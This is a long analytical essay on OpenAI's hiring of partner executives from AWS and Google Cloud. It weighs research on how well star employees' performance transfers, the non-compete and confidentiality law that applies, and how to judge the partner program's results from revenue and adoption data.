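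Another job addresses the problem that the cloud providers' salespeople have too many other products to sell. OpenAI's *Strategic Cloud Partner Enablement Lead* trains the providers' sales and technical staff to recognize customers who could use OpenAI's models and to work with OpenAI on the sale. Experience with AWS, Google Cloud or Oracle is helpful but not essential, and the pay is $226,000 to $250,000 plus equity. OpenAI measures success partly by training attendance and badges, and partly by whether joint sales increase.

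This makes it easy to understand why OpenAI hired Jason Adae and Brian Kane, though it doesn't prove that either has every skill on the list. Most of these jobs concern AWS, where OpenAI has had products to sell since June. Few if any are specific to Google Cloud, perhaps because OpenAI has little to sell there yet or because Kane and his team already fill the positions.

CRN reported Kane's move from Google Cloud about three weeks before OpenAI and Google Cloud announced their agreement. It seems more likely that OpenAI hired him to generate sales from an agreement it already expected than that he brought the agreement with him. The companies had to settle prices, billing, data handling and which models to include, which would have been hard to do in three weeks. They had been free to negotiate since April, and OpenAI has a separate team for such contracts. Kane may have helped with the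 final details, particularly if he started work before the announcement. While Google keeps the models in a private preview, his team can look for customers and help them run tests, but it can't put a finished system into service through Google Cloud.

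## How much an executive can bring from a former employer

Brian Kane knows how Google Cloud sells with partners, but he no longer has Google's staff, budget or customer records. The other people OpenAI hired from Google Cloud and AWS are in much the same position. They can bring general skill in building partner programs, knowledge of how one cloud provider works, and the trust of people at partner firms. They also know confidential information, such as prices and customers' plans, that they are mostly not allowed to use.

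There seems to be no research on partner executives in particular. The nearest evidence comes from stock analysts, lobbyists, financial advisers and patent attorneys.

### Star analysts who changed banks

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. All of them had appeared in Institutional Investor magazine's annual rankings, for which professional investors score analysts on their forecasts, service and industry knowledge. Fewer than 5% of analysts made the list in 1996. When stars changed banks, their performance fell by about 20% on average and was still below its old level five years later.

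Analysts are a good group to study because little besides the employer changes when they move. Most stay in the New York area, cover the same industry and serve the same investors. On Wall Street, 85% of the people interviewed thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the employer. The decline in performance after a move suggests that the old bank had contributed more than they realized. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour.

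*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that performance fell most among analysts who moved alone or joined a weaker firm. Analysts who moved between equally strong firms did worse for two years. Those who joined a stronger firm or brought teammates showed no significant decline.

An analyst who can persuade a whole team to leave is probably in a strong position already, and that may be what protected these analysts, rather than the colleagues they brought. Bringing colleagues also doesn't always work. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, Arthur Kirsch took 70 of its people to County NatWest, a smaller competitor. Most of the stars left within two years because they couldn't rebuild their business there.

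*Revisiting the Portability of Performance Paradox* (Raffiee and Byun, 2020) found a similar decline among American lobbyists, whose new firms used them less after a move. The decline was smaller and shorter if the lobbyist brought relationships along or had skills that complemented those of the new firm. Having skills similar to the firm's didn't help. The evidence is descriptive, so it doesn't establish that the relationships or skills caused the difference. But lobbyists are a better comparison than analysts, because much of their value, like that of a partnership executive, lies in the people they know.

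A partner executive probably depends on an employer more than an analyst does. An analyst can write a report alone, but Jason Adae needs a salesperson at AWS to cooperate and a customer to agree before he can produce a result. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Stars Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* draws a similar distinction within finance. Brokers who serve private investors are easy to hire from outside, while salespeople who serve large institutions tend to work in teams, and firms do better to develop them internally. Adae's job is much more like that of the institutional salespeople.

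In *Can They Take it With Them?*, an early version of the analyst study, Groysberg and Nanda (2004) argued that if even star analysts have skills tied to one firm, people in many other professions probably do too. That is plausible, but the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to OpenAI's hires, because nobody ranks partner directors every year and it is hard to say whether OpenAI is a stronger or weaker firm for them than the one they left. OpenAI's partner program is much newer than Google Cloud's and has less money behind it, but customers are eager for OpenAI's products, which must make a partner director's job easier.

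Stars who have moved once also tend to move again. In the analyst study, about 36% left their new bank within three years, and another 29% left in the next two. At that rate, OpenAI would lose two or three of the seven executives discussed here by 2029. Kapase told CRN that she was at OpenAI "for the long haul".

### A program team that moved together

Of these hires, Kapase and Philip Larson come closest to the analysts who moved with colleagues. The dates below come from CRN's *Google Cloud’s Global VP Departs, Replaced By Snowflake Channel Superstar* and its July report on Larson. Some are approximate because CRN often gives the length of a job without exact dates.

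| Company | Kapase | Larson | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | About 2006 to 2019 | 2010 to 2018 | About eight years |
| Snowflake | About 2019 to late 2023 | 2019 to 2024 | About four years |
| Google Cloud | December 2023 to March 2026 | 2018 to 2019, and 2024 to July 2026 | Nearly two years |
| OpenAI | Since April 2026 | Since July 2026 | Since July |

Kapase and Larson have worked at the same company for about 14 of the past 16 years, and Larson seems to have arrived after Kapase each time. The total excludes Larson's first period at Google Cloud, because Kapase was not there yet. Kapase was at Google Cloud for two years and three months, although CRN called her a three-year veteran when she joined OpenAI.

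Their jobs were also closely related. At VMware, Kapase rose to vice president for partner sales, incentives and programs, while Larson was responsible for the worldwide programs. Kapase launched Snowflake's partner network in 2020, and Larson led its design and rollout. Both then worked on the program that Google Cloud opened in January 2026. OpenAI's program is at least the third new one they have worked on together, so they should need little time to learn how to divide the work or settle a disagreement.

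The comparison with the analysts is limited, though, because analysts who brought a team brought the other analysts, salespeople and traders who did much of the daily work. Most of the staff who ran Google Cloud's program under Kapase and Larson are presumably still at Google.

The general design of a program is easy to take to a new employer, and OpenAI's resembles Google Cloud's. Both have three levels, which Google calls Select, Premier and Diamond. CRN's *Google Cloud Partner Program Chief Departs* reports that Kapase said in late 2025 that Google would stop measuring "program work" and instead reward joint sales and good delivery. Both are also among OpenAI's main criteria for moving a partner up. But many vendors have three levels, and anyone could have borrowed these ideas from Google's public announcements. The resemblance shows that Kapase applied a familiar approach, but it doesn't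 show that she took anything belonging to Google.

This kind of skill is probably the most useful thing the two brought, since OpenAI had plenty of engineers but little experience of running a partner program. Raffiee and Byun's results suggest that newcomers do better when they fill such a gap. Work by John Mawdsley and colleagues, described in HEC Paris' *Research*, offers some support. They found that star hires often hurt performance, especially when they disrupt an existing team, and OpenAI's partner team was so new that there was less to disrupt. However, they also found better results when stars joined groups that were already performing well, and a new team hasn't had time to reach that point.

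### Knowing how AWS and Google Cloud work

When people change jobs, much of what they know about their old employer's procedures normally becomes useless. Adae and Kane are unusual because OpenAI sells through the companies they left. Adae should know what information AWS's staff want before they will help with a sale, and Kane should know which department at Google has to approve a discount. OpenAI hired them partly for this kind of knowledge, which analysts lost the use of when they changed banks.

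An executive's contacts at a former employer are less useful from outside. An AWS manager can ask a colleague to call a customer that afternoon, while Adae now has to persuade someone at another company to do it.

The knowledge also goes out of date. Google Cloud closed its old partner program on 15 January 2026 and opened the new one, so anyone who had left a month earlier would have known outdated rules. Ignacio Guillen left AWS in April, before OpenAI's models were generally available there, so he would have had little chance to learn from the inside how AWS sells them. OpenAI can keep its people's knowledge current by working with AWS every day. Within a year or two, a capable person who had never worked at AWS might know nearly as much about selling OpenAI's models there as someone who had.

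A company may even benefit when an employee leaves to work for a client. In *Gone but not lost*, Somaya, Williamson and Lorinkova (2008) studied patent attorneys' moves between law firms and Fortune 500 companies. They argued that an attorney who joins a client may then help choose which outside firm gets its patent work, and already knows and trusts the old firm. If the attorney joins a competing law firm, the old firm loses those relationships to its competitor. *Rethinking the 'War for Talent'*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that draws on this research, advises managers to look for opportunities in employees' moves instead of only trying to prevent them.

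Someone who leaves Google Cloud for OpenAI is joining both a partner and a competitor. Suppose that, once OpenAI's models are generally available on Google Cloud, Kane's team persuades a retailer to spend $1 million on them there, and Google keeps 20%. If the retailer would otherwise have bought the models through Microsoft's Azure, Google gains $200,000 in revenue. If it would otherwise have spent the $1 million on Gemini, Google loses $800,000 in revenue but avoids the expense of running Gemini for that retailer. Kane would have done the same work in either case, and he and Google might never know what the retailer would otherwise have bought.

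Patent attorneys are a useful comparison because they also work on the relationship between two organizations. But a law firm and its client don't normally sell competing products, so the research can't show whether AWS and Google Cloud gain or lose from these hires. I suspect the effect differs between the two, and the evidence so far leans toward a gain for AWS, which has its own models but depends less on them than Google does on Gemini.

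Even moves to a direct competitor can help two companies work together. ESMT Berlin's *The upside of losing innovative employees to competitors* describes research finding that such employees act as "bridges" and increase collaboration between their old and new employers. Negotiations often fail because each side knows too little about the other, and a former employee can explain what the old company wants. OpenAI's agreements with AWS and Google Cloud had much larger causes than any executive's change of jobs. Adae and Kane are more likely to help with ordinary problems afterward, such as a sales lead that nobody at the cloud provider has answered.

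### Whether partners follow the person

Research on financial advisers gives some idea of how much business follows a person to a new employer. In *Unlocking clients*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2021) studied the Broker Protocol, an agreement under which brokerage firms let departing advisers take their clients without being sued. Because firms joined at different times, they could compare those that had joined with those that had not. About 40% of client assets followed advisers when they moved. At that rate, an adviser who managed $100 million would bring about $40 million to the new firm.

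Raffiee (2017), in *Employee Mobility and Interfirm Relationship Transfer*, used records of American federal lobbyists from 1998 to 2014 to study what makes clients follow a departing employee. Raffiee found that clients were more likely to follow a lobbyist they had hired repeatedly, and less likely if they had a long history with the lobbyist's firm. Clients with several kinds of tie to the firm were also more likely to stay.

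By that reasoning, few Google Cloud partners would leave Google for Kapase. They have trained engineers in Google's products, installed those products for customers and earned a rank in Google's program. But they don't have to leave, because a firm can join OpenAI's program and stay in Google's. This makes it much easier for partners to follow her than for an investor to follow an adviser, but it also makes their joining worth less to OpenAI. A partner might join out of regard for Kapase and train three people, but keep recommending Gemini.

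Some partners trusted her personally. In CRN's *Google Partners ‘Saddened’ And ‘Shocked’ By Sudden Exit Of Channel Leader*, Brooks Borcherding, chief executive of the Google Cloud partner Pythian, called her a good ally who was always available by phone. The head of another partner, who wouldn't be named, said she called him herself whenever she had bad news. These remarks are better evidence of trust than most of what partners said later, because the two men were describing past experience and had less to gain from flattering her when they didn't yet know where she was going.

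Quantiphi, an AI services firm, is the clearest case of a relationship that lasted through a change of employer. Jhon Alexander, a marketing leader there, told CRN in April that the firm had worked with Kapase at both Snowflake and Google Cloud, and he welcomed her move to OpenAI as a big opportunity for Quantiphi. He had a strong incentive to be positive, since she now decides how OpenAI treats its partners. Quantiphi did work with her at two companies, but it may have chosen Snowflake and Google Cloud for their products and not because she worked there.

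An executive at a Google Cloud partner came closest to saying the hires would change what his firm did. He told CRN anonymously in July that Larson's departure was a loss for Google's partners and that he had become more interested in joining OpenAI's program. His reasons included OpenAI's spending on experienced staff and the launch of the program itself, so it is unclear how much Larson's departure influenced him. His firm was still finding out what OpenAI required.

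Justin Copie, the head of Innovative Solutions, told Haranas in October that people from AWS and Google Cloud can start working with partners quickly because they already know the business. That fits the evidence on procedures, but his firm had plans for OpenAI's models on AWS, so he had a reason to praise the hires before they had accomplished much.

Sepehr Noorizadeh of BizCloud Experts said even less about what the executives could bring. He told Haranas that he expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's partner businesses to keep growing, and that many customers now already use Claude or GPT on a cloud platform when they come to his firm. If customers already want the models, partners have a reason to work with OpenAI no matter who runs its program.

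A well-known hire can also influence firms that have never met the person. Kevin Damghani, who runs the Michigan managed service provider ITPartners+, said in CRN's *Partners See Big OpenAI Codex Opportunity With Hiring Of Colleen Kapase* that hiring an experienced partner executive showed that OpenAI understood what had been missing. He hoped for a program that would let firms like his earn recurring revenue from Codex. Kapase's reputation may have attracted partners before she had done anything at OpenAI, but it won't keep Damghani's interest if OpenAI doesn't offer such a program.

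All of these people run or represent firms that sell AI services, and CRN's reporters chose whom to quote. A partner indifferent to the hires would have had little reason to talk to CRN. A handful of comments can show that some partners care who runs OpenAI's program, but not how many of its roughly 2,500 firms do.

### What Google lost

Google Cloud immediately replaced Kapase with David Smith, who had spent 27 years at Microsoft and joined Google four months before she left. Partners were cautious about him at first. Allen Falcon, chief executive of Cumulus Global, said he was open to new ideas but hoped Smith would meet partners of different kinds and from different regions.

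Kapase had herself replaced Bronwyn Hastings, who left after two and a half years, so Google's partners had to get used to a third leader in less than three years. That turnover limits how much any partner could have depended on Kapase personally. After Dali Rajic left in August, the head of a Google Cloud partner, speaking anonymously, told CRN that Google could replace its executives "seamlessly".

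Google Cloud's revenue shows no damage either. It rose from $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after Kapase left. Demand for AI probably accounts for most of that growth, and losing a partner executive would take longer to affect sales. Partners may also have lost help that doesn't appear in revenue, such as someone to call about a late payment. But Google kept the program's rules, staff and partner contracts, and had a successor ready.

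### What they may take with them

The law distinguishes between working for a competitor and using a former employer's secrets. A non-compete clause forbids an employee from working for a competitor for a time after leaving. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has refused to enforce such clauses against employees since the 19th century, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, California law has declared them void even if the employee signed the contract in another state, and employees can sue an employer that tries to enforce one.

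Washington State, where Amazon has its headquarters, still allows some non-compete agreements. Under a law in force since 2020, a non-compete is void unless the employee earns more than a threshold that rises each year and is now well over $100,000. A senior partner manager at AWS almost certainly earns enough for a non-compete to be valid. Courts presume that a term longer than 18 months is unreasonable. On 30 June 2027, a new state law will make nearly all non-competes void, including those already signed.

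British courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information or relationships with customers. Non-competes of six to twelve months are common for senior staff. The government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but never passed it into law, and in November 2025 it began consulting on other options, including a ban. The courts' test still appears to apply. British law matters most for Adae, who ran partner sales for AWS in the UK and Ireland. A British employer can also put someone on garden leave, which means paying them to stay at home during their notice period while their knowledge goes out of date.

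Amazon has gone to court over such moves before. In 2012 it sued Daniel Powers, a sales executive who had left AWS for Google. A federal judge in Seattle refused to enforce his contract's general ban on competing but barred him from working with his former AWS customers for nine months after his departure. Amazon sued again when two more executives left AWS for Google Cloud: Philip Moyer, who worked in sales, in 2019, and Brian Hall, a vice president of product marketing, in 2020. Both still went on to work at Google Cloud, Moyer until he became chief executive of the video company Vimeo in 2024, and Hall as a vice president of marketing.

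These suits may still have discouraged other employees from leaving, since few people want to start a new job with a lawsuit. A company might also sue even if it expects to lose in the end, because a delay of several months can make an executive's knowledge of prices and product plans much less useful.

CRN's reports on the 2026 hires don't mention any lawsuit or threat of one. There could still have been a private dispute, because companies often settle these matters through letters between lawyers, and the executives' contracts are not public. Guillen joined OpenAI six months after leaving AWS and spent part of that time at Eliza. Nothing suggests that a contract kept him from joining OpenAI sooner.

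Amazon also has much less reason to sue over these hires than it had in 2019. Google Cloud was only a competitor then, whereas Amazon has invested in OpenAI and earns money when Adae sells OpenAI's models through AWS. A lawsuit against him would make it harder for Amazon and OpenAI to work together. Google has a similar but weaker reason not to sue, since it has only just begun to distribute OpenAI's models.

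Duties of confidence apply in all these places, including California, and don't end when the job does. An employee may use general skill and experience at a new company but not the old employer's trade secrets. Kane can use what he has learned about running a joint sale, but he can't bring a list of Google's customers and their contract expiry dates, or tell OpenAI what discount Google secretly offers a competitor.

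Knowledge of a former employer's confidential terms could be worth far more than an executive's salary. If AWS asked to keep 20% of OpenAI's sales on Bedrock, and a former AWS manager knew that it had accepted 12% from another developer, the difference would be $80 million a year on $1 billion of sales. OpenAI would be in serious legal trouble if it used that knowledge to bargain for a lower rate, though AWS might find the misuse hard to prove. California courts won't keep someone out of a job merely because they might reveal secrets there, so the former employer has to show that misuse has happened or is a real threat.

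The simplest precaution is to keep former AWS and Google employees out of price negotiations with their old employers for about a year. OpenAI already has a separate team that negotiates with cloud providers, which makes this easier. But Adae and Kane manage the resulting sales, and colleagues would naturally ask them for advice when an agreement comes up for renewal. CRN's reports don't mention any rule about what the two may discuss.

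## What the results so far show

Four months after the Partner Network opened, Colleen Kapase reported about 2,500 partner firms and almost 300,000 badges. OpenAI has not published how many people hold those badges or how much its partners have sold. Its sales to businesses grew very fast over the summer, but the timing suggests this was mainly because of new models.

### What a partner program can count

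The number of firms admitted is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative, because a vendor can raise it by admitting almost anyone. By the end of August, about 42,000 companies had registered with Anthropic's Claude Partner Network, but fewer than 2,000 had earned its certifications, according to Millward's *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Claude Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* (2026). Either figure could be reported as the number of "partners". OpenAI's 2,500 firms had to apply and be accepted, but it is unclear how many have trained staff.

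Certifications measure training. They matter if the people who hold them go on to work on customers' projects, which some never will.

Sales are closer to what OpenAI wants, but there are two ways to count them. In a partner-sourced sale, the partner found the customer. In a partner-assisted sale, OpenAI already knew the customer and the partner helped close the deal. If OpenAI made ten sales of $1 million each, and partners found the customers for two and helped close five others, it could report $2 million in partner-sourced sales or $7 million in sales involving partners. If it would have won four of the five assisted sales anyway, partners added $3 million.

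The distinction between the two is easy to dispute. In the invented insurance sale, the consultancy brought in the head of claims, but an OpenAI salesperson had been trying to get a meeting there for months. Google Cloud gives its partners credit for influence before a sale, and Redmond Channel Partner asks how Google measures that influence. The publication expects firms with good relationships at Google to benefit most.

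The best test is whether the customer still uses the system a year later. No project that began under OpenAI's program can meet that test before July 2027. License renewals will provide earlier but imperfect evidence for some customers. A company can renew licenses that few employees use, or keep a good system but switch it to another developer's model.

OpenAI must already have much of this information, since it ranks partners partly by their sales and deployments. Anthropic publishes more, letting customers search its directory by a firm's number of certified staff and working systems. It also reviews each firm's standing every quarter, according to Sugue (2026), in *Making Sense joins Anthropic's Claude partner network*. These reviews and the 12-month limit on the deployments it counts keep firms from relying on old work for their standing, but they don't show how many systems last.

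### Progress toward 300,000

OpenAI would need to certify about 12,400 people a week to reach 300,000 between 15 July and 31 December. Anthropic opened its network on 12 March and had issued about 85,000 certifications by 31 August, or about 3,500 a week. OpenAI's target is about three and a half times what Anthropic achieved from a similar start in almost the same length of time (169 days for OpenAI, 172 for Anthropic).

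Anthropic's certifications were speeding up, though. It had certified just over 10,000 people by 3 June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Updates Partner Program As Enterprise AI Adoption Grows* (2026). It reported 36,000 in July and about 75,000 at the end of August, an increase of roughly 5,000 a week over the summer. Steve Corfield, who runs Anthropic's partner business, told Millward that one event in Bengaluru was meant to certify 5,000 people and had a waiting list of 29,000. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a newer total.

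According to Anthropic, 75,000 people held 85,000 certifications at the end of August, an average of 1.13 each.

OpenAI publicly reports the number of badges earned, and one person can earn several. If Kapase was right that the count would pass 300,000 in November, partners' employees earned about 15,000 badges a week after the program opened, or somewhat fewer if some started earlier. At Anthropic's ratio of badges to people, 300,000 badges would belong to about 265,000 people. OpenAI offers about 15 kinds of badge, so its average per person is probably higher. If each person held three, only 100,000 people would be certified, and OpenAI would have to certify another 200,000 in December to keep its written promise.

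How hard a badge is to earn matters just as much. In July, Anthropic had 36,000 certified people, but more than 400,000 had completed its free training. If an OpenAI badge takes little more than finishing a course, OpenAI's 300,000 should be compared with Anthropic's 400,000 rather than its 36,000. Haranas describes the OpenAI training as rigorous, which suggests that a badge takes more than that.

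Corfield joined Anthropic in November 2025 after ten years in Salesforce's partner organization and earlier jobs at Microsoft, Oracle and Sun Microsystems. So a company evidently doesn't need a partner chief from AWS or Google Cloud to build a large program quickly, at least when customers want its product as much as they want Claude.

### OpenAI's sales to businesses

The first figures that overlap with the Partner Network are for July. OpenAI's annualized revenue (the current pace of sales projected over 12 months) grew more than 20%, with 32% growth for business customers, according to an August note to staff from Greg Brockman reported by Business Standard. The 32% most likely refers to revenue from businesses rather than their number. Brockman gave no starting level for either figure.

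On 4 November Brockman said that annualized revenue had risen 70% in the third quarter and that annualized business revenue had doubled, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026). If business revenue grew 32% in July and doubled over the quarter, it grew more slowly in August and September, by an average of 23% a month. The Partner Network was open for barely half of July, and Dali Rajic had not yet started.

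Brockman credited work done before July, especially the model GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks, both released on 9 July. His praise for the products is somewhat more credible because he had brought in Rajic himself and had good reason to praise the sales side.

Without the starting level, even professional investors overestimated OpenAI's revenue. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that they applied the 70% growth to a figure of about $40 billion for August and arrived at roughly $70 billion. The correct figure for September was about $50 billion. Growth of 70% over the quarter therefore implies about $29 billion at the end of June.

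OpenAI's actual revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to a person familiar with the figures cited in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026). Brockman's 70% figure is higher because he compared the pace at the end of each quarter rather than revenue for the whole quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% in the same quarter, to about $17 billion. Anthropic also had a new partner program but none of the executives OpenAI hired, so those hires aren't needed to explain OpenAI's similar growth.

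The dollar amounts are harder to compare than the growth rates. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the provider's share as a cost. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told investors this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says this follows the accounting rules because it sets the price and provides the service.

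OpenAI also said in August that more than 2 million businesses used its products, twice as many as a year earlier. A shop with two ChatGPT accounts and a bank with 50,000 would each count as one business in that total.

Annualized revenue then stalled in the autumn, by which time all the new partner executives were in place. It makes little sense to blame them for the pause or to credit them with July's results.

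### The claim about Bedrock

OpenAI made its most specific claim about its sales through AWS on 1 December, when it said that in less than six months on Amazon Bedrock its models had "grown faster than any other provider". It didn't say whether it was measuring growth by spending, customers or the amount of text processed. It also didn't say whether it was comparing each developer's first six months on Bedrock or everyone's growth since June.

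A newcomer can easily grow fastest. If OpenAI's monthly sales on Bedrock rose from $1 million to $20 million while Anthropic's rose from $500 million to $1 billion, OpenAI would have grown 20-fold and Anthropic would only have doubled. Anthropic would still have added 26 times as much money. (These amounts are invented, since neither company publishes them.)

OpenAI already had some users on Bedrock before its best models became generally available there in June. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that thousands of AWS customers were using the models it lets anyone download. The December claim probably leaves these users out, because the six months it covers began with the June release.

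Bedrock was also growing fast. Amazon says customers' spending on it rose 170% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, before OpenAI's best models arrived. Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026) reports that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it in the third quarter as a year earlier. A popular new model would probably have sold well in those months with little help from a partner team.

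The claim is probably true in some sense, since AWS sells all these models and would know if it were false. But it covers every kind of customer worldwide, and Jason Adae works with AWS in one region.

### An outside measure of adoption

The best independent figures come from Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses. In June, the last full month before the Partner Network opened, 39.5% of the businesses in Ramp's index paid OpenAI and 42.4% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). In October, 40.6% paid OpenAI, the same as in September, and 44.8% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). OpenAI gained 1.1 percentage points over those four months and Anthropic gained 2.4. Nearly all of OpenAI's gain came in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, which also questions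 how useful the measure still is now that more than half of businesses pay for AI.

Ramp changed its method after April, and the change accounts for about seven of the eight points OpenAI appears to have gained by October. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) gives OpenAI's April figure under the old method as 32.3%.

The index also covers these executives' work poorly. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), it draws on payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. A company that buys OpenAI's models through AWS pays Amazon, and one that buys ChatGPT from a reseller pays the reseller. Ramp would probably miss both, so Adae and Brian Kane could succeed without any change in the index. It also leaves out nearly all of Adae's customers because they are outside the United States.

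Ramp's spending data are more useful for judging what partners could change. One percent of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses in the index, and most of that 1% are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Businesses in the 1% spend a median of about $10,200 per employee each month, while the median business overall spends $16.32. Partners are supposed to help ordinary companies find uses for AI, so the overall median should rise if the program works, and in October it rose by 93 cents.

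There is a hint of such a change. In October, customer support departments accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. A partner might well install a system for answering customers' questions, but the companies may have built theirs themselves. Ramp doesn't record who did the work.

### Separating the hires from everything else

Within seven months OpenAI changed nearly everything that could affect its sales to businesses.

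| Month in 2026 | Executive joining or in the news | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| April | Kapase | New contract with Microsoft; first preview on AWS |
| June | | Partner Network announcement; general availability on AWS |
| July | Larson, Adae | Partner Network opening; GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work |
| August | Rajic | Price cuts on some models, reported by mid-month |
| September | Kane | GPT-6 Astra on AWS |
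| October | Guillen | Private preview on Google Cloud |

Price cuts alone make sales figures hard to interpret. The average price of using AI models fell 21% in the month before Ramp's November report, while businesses' usage-based spending on OpenAI's models rose 2.1%. If OpenAI's prices fell by the average amount, its customers used about 29% more. Even if a partner team had brought in much of that extra use, it would have added little to revenue.

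Partners' own explanations don't separate the causes either. In July, Justin Copie of Innovative Solutions told Haranas that his firm was looking at OpenAI "because of what they're doing with AWS". By September, according to Haranas, Copie wanted closer ties with OpenAI and Anthropic because of their partner programs and the executives they had hired, and he also mentioned that both were household names. All of these reasons may be sincere, but he probably couldn't say how much each one mattered.

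OpenAI's share-offering document could provide more evidence. OpenAI filed a confidential draft in June and must publish a version before it lists its shares, which it expects to do in 2027. Anthropic's filing suggests which figures to look for. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud providers, and the fees it paid to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

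Those fees show why sales alone are a poor measure of success. In 2025 the cloud providers kept about 16 cents of every dollar they sold for Anthropic, according to a Reuters calculation in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic's published growth rates imply revenue of about $16.4 billion for the first half of 2026, including about $7.9 billion through cloud providers. If nearly all the new fees went to those providers, their share had risen to about 34 cents. Other partners may have received some of the fees, but a company could clearly double its sales through partners without coming close to doubling the amount it keeps.

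Even that level of detail wouldn't show how much revenue a partner team brought in, because the 48% includes customers who had chosen Claude themselves and used AWS only to pay for it. To show this, OpenAI would need to report partner-sourced revenue separately from sales that a cloud provider only billed, with quarterly figures from before the hires. Renewal rates for customers with and without a partner would also help, as long as the two groups were of similar size and in similar industries.

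A comparison between regions would be more convincing. OpenAI has been advertising for partner directors in Japan, Singapore and India, while Adae has covered Europe, the Middle East and Africa since the summer. The models and prices are broadly the same everywhere. Suppose sales through AWS rose from $10 million to $18 million in a region with a director, and from $10 million to $15 million in a similar region without one yet. The extra $3 million would be a reasonable first estimate of what the director and their team added. Gurun and colleagues compared brokerage firms in much the same way. However, OpenAI probably hires for the most promising regions first, which would make its directors look more effective than they are.

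Such a comparison would still measure the value of having a partner director, not the value of hiring one from AWS. Without Adae, OpenAI would have hired someone else, perhaps from Microsoft or Salesforce, who would also have had GPT-6 to sell.
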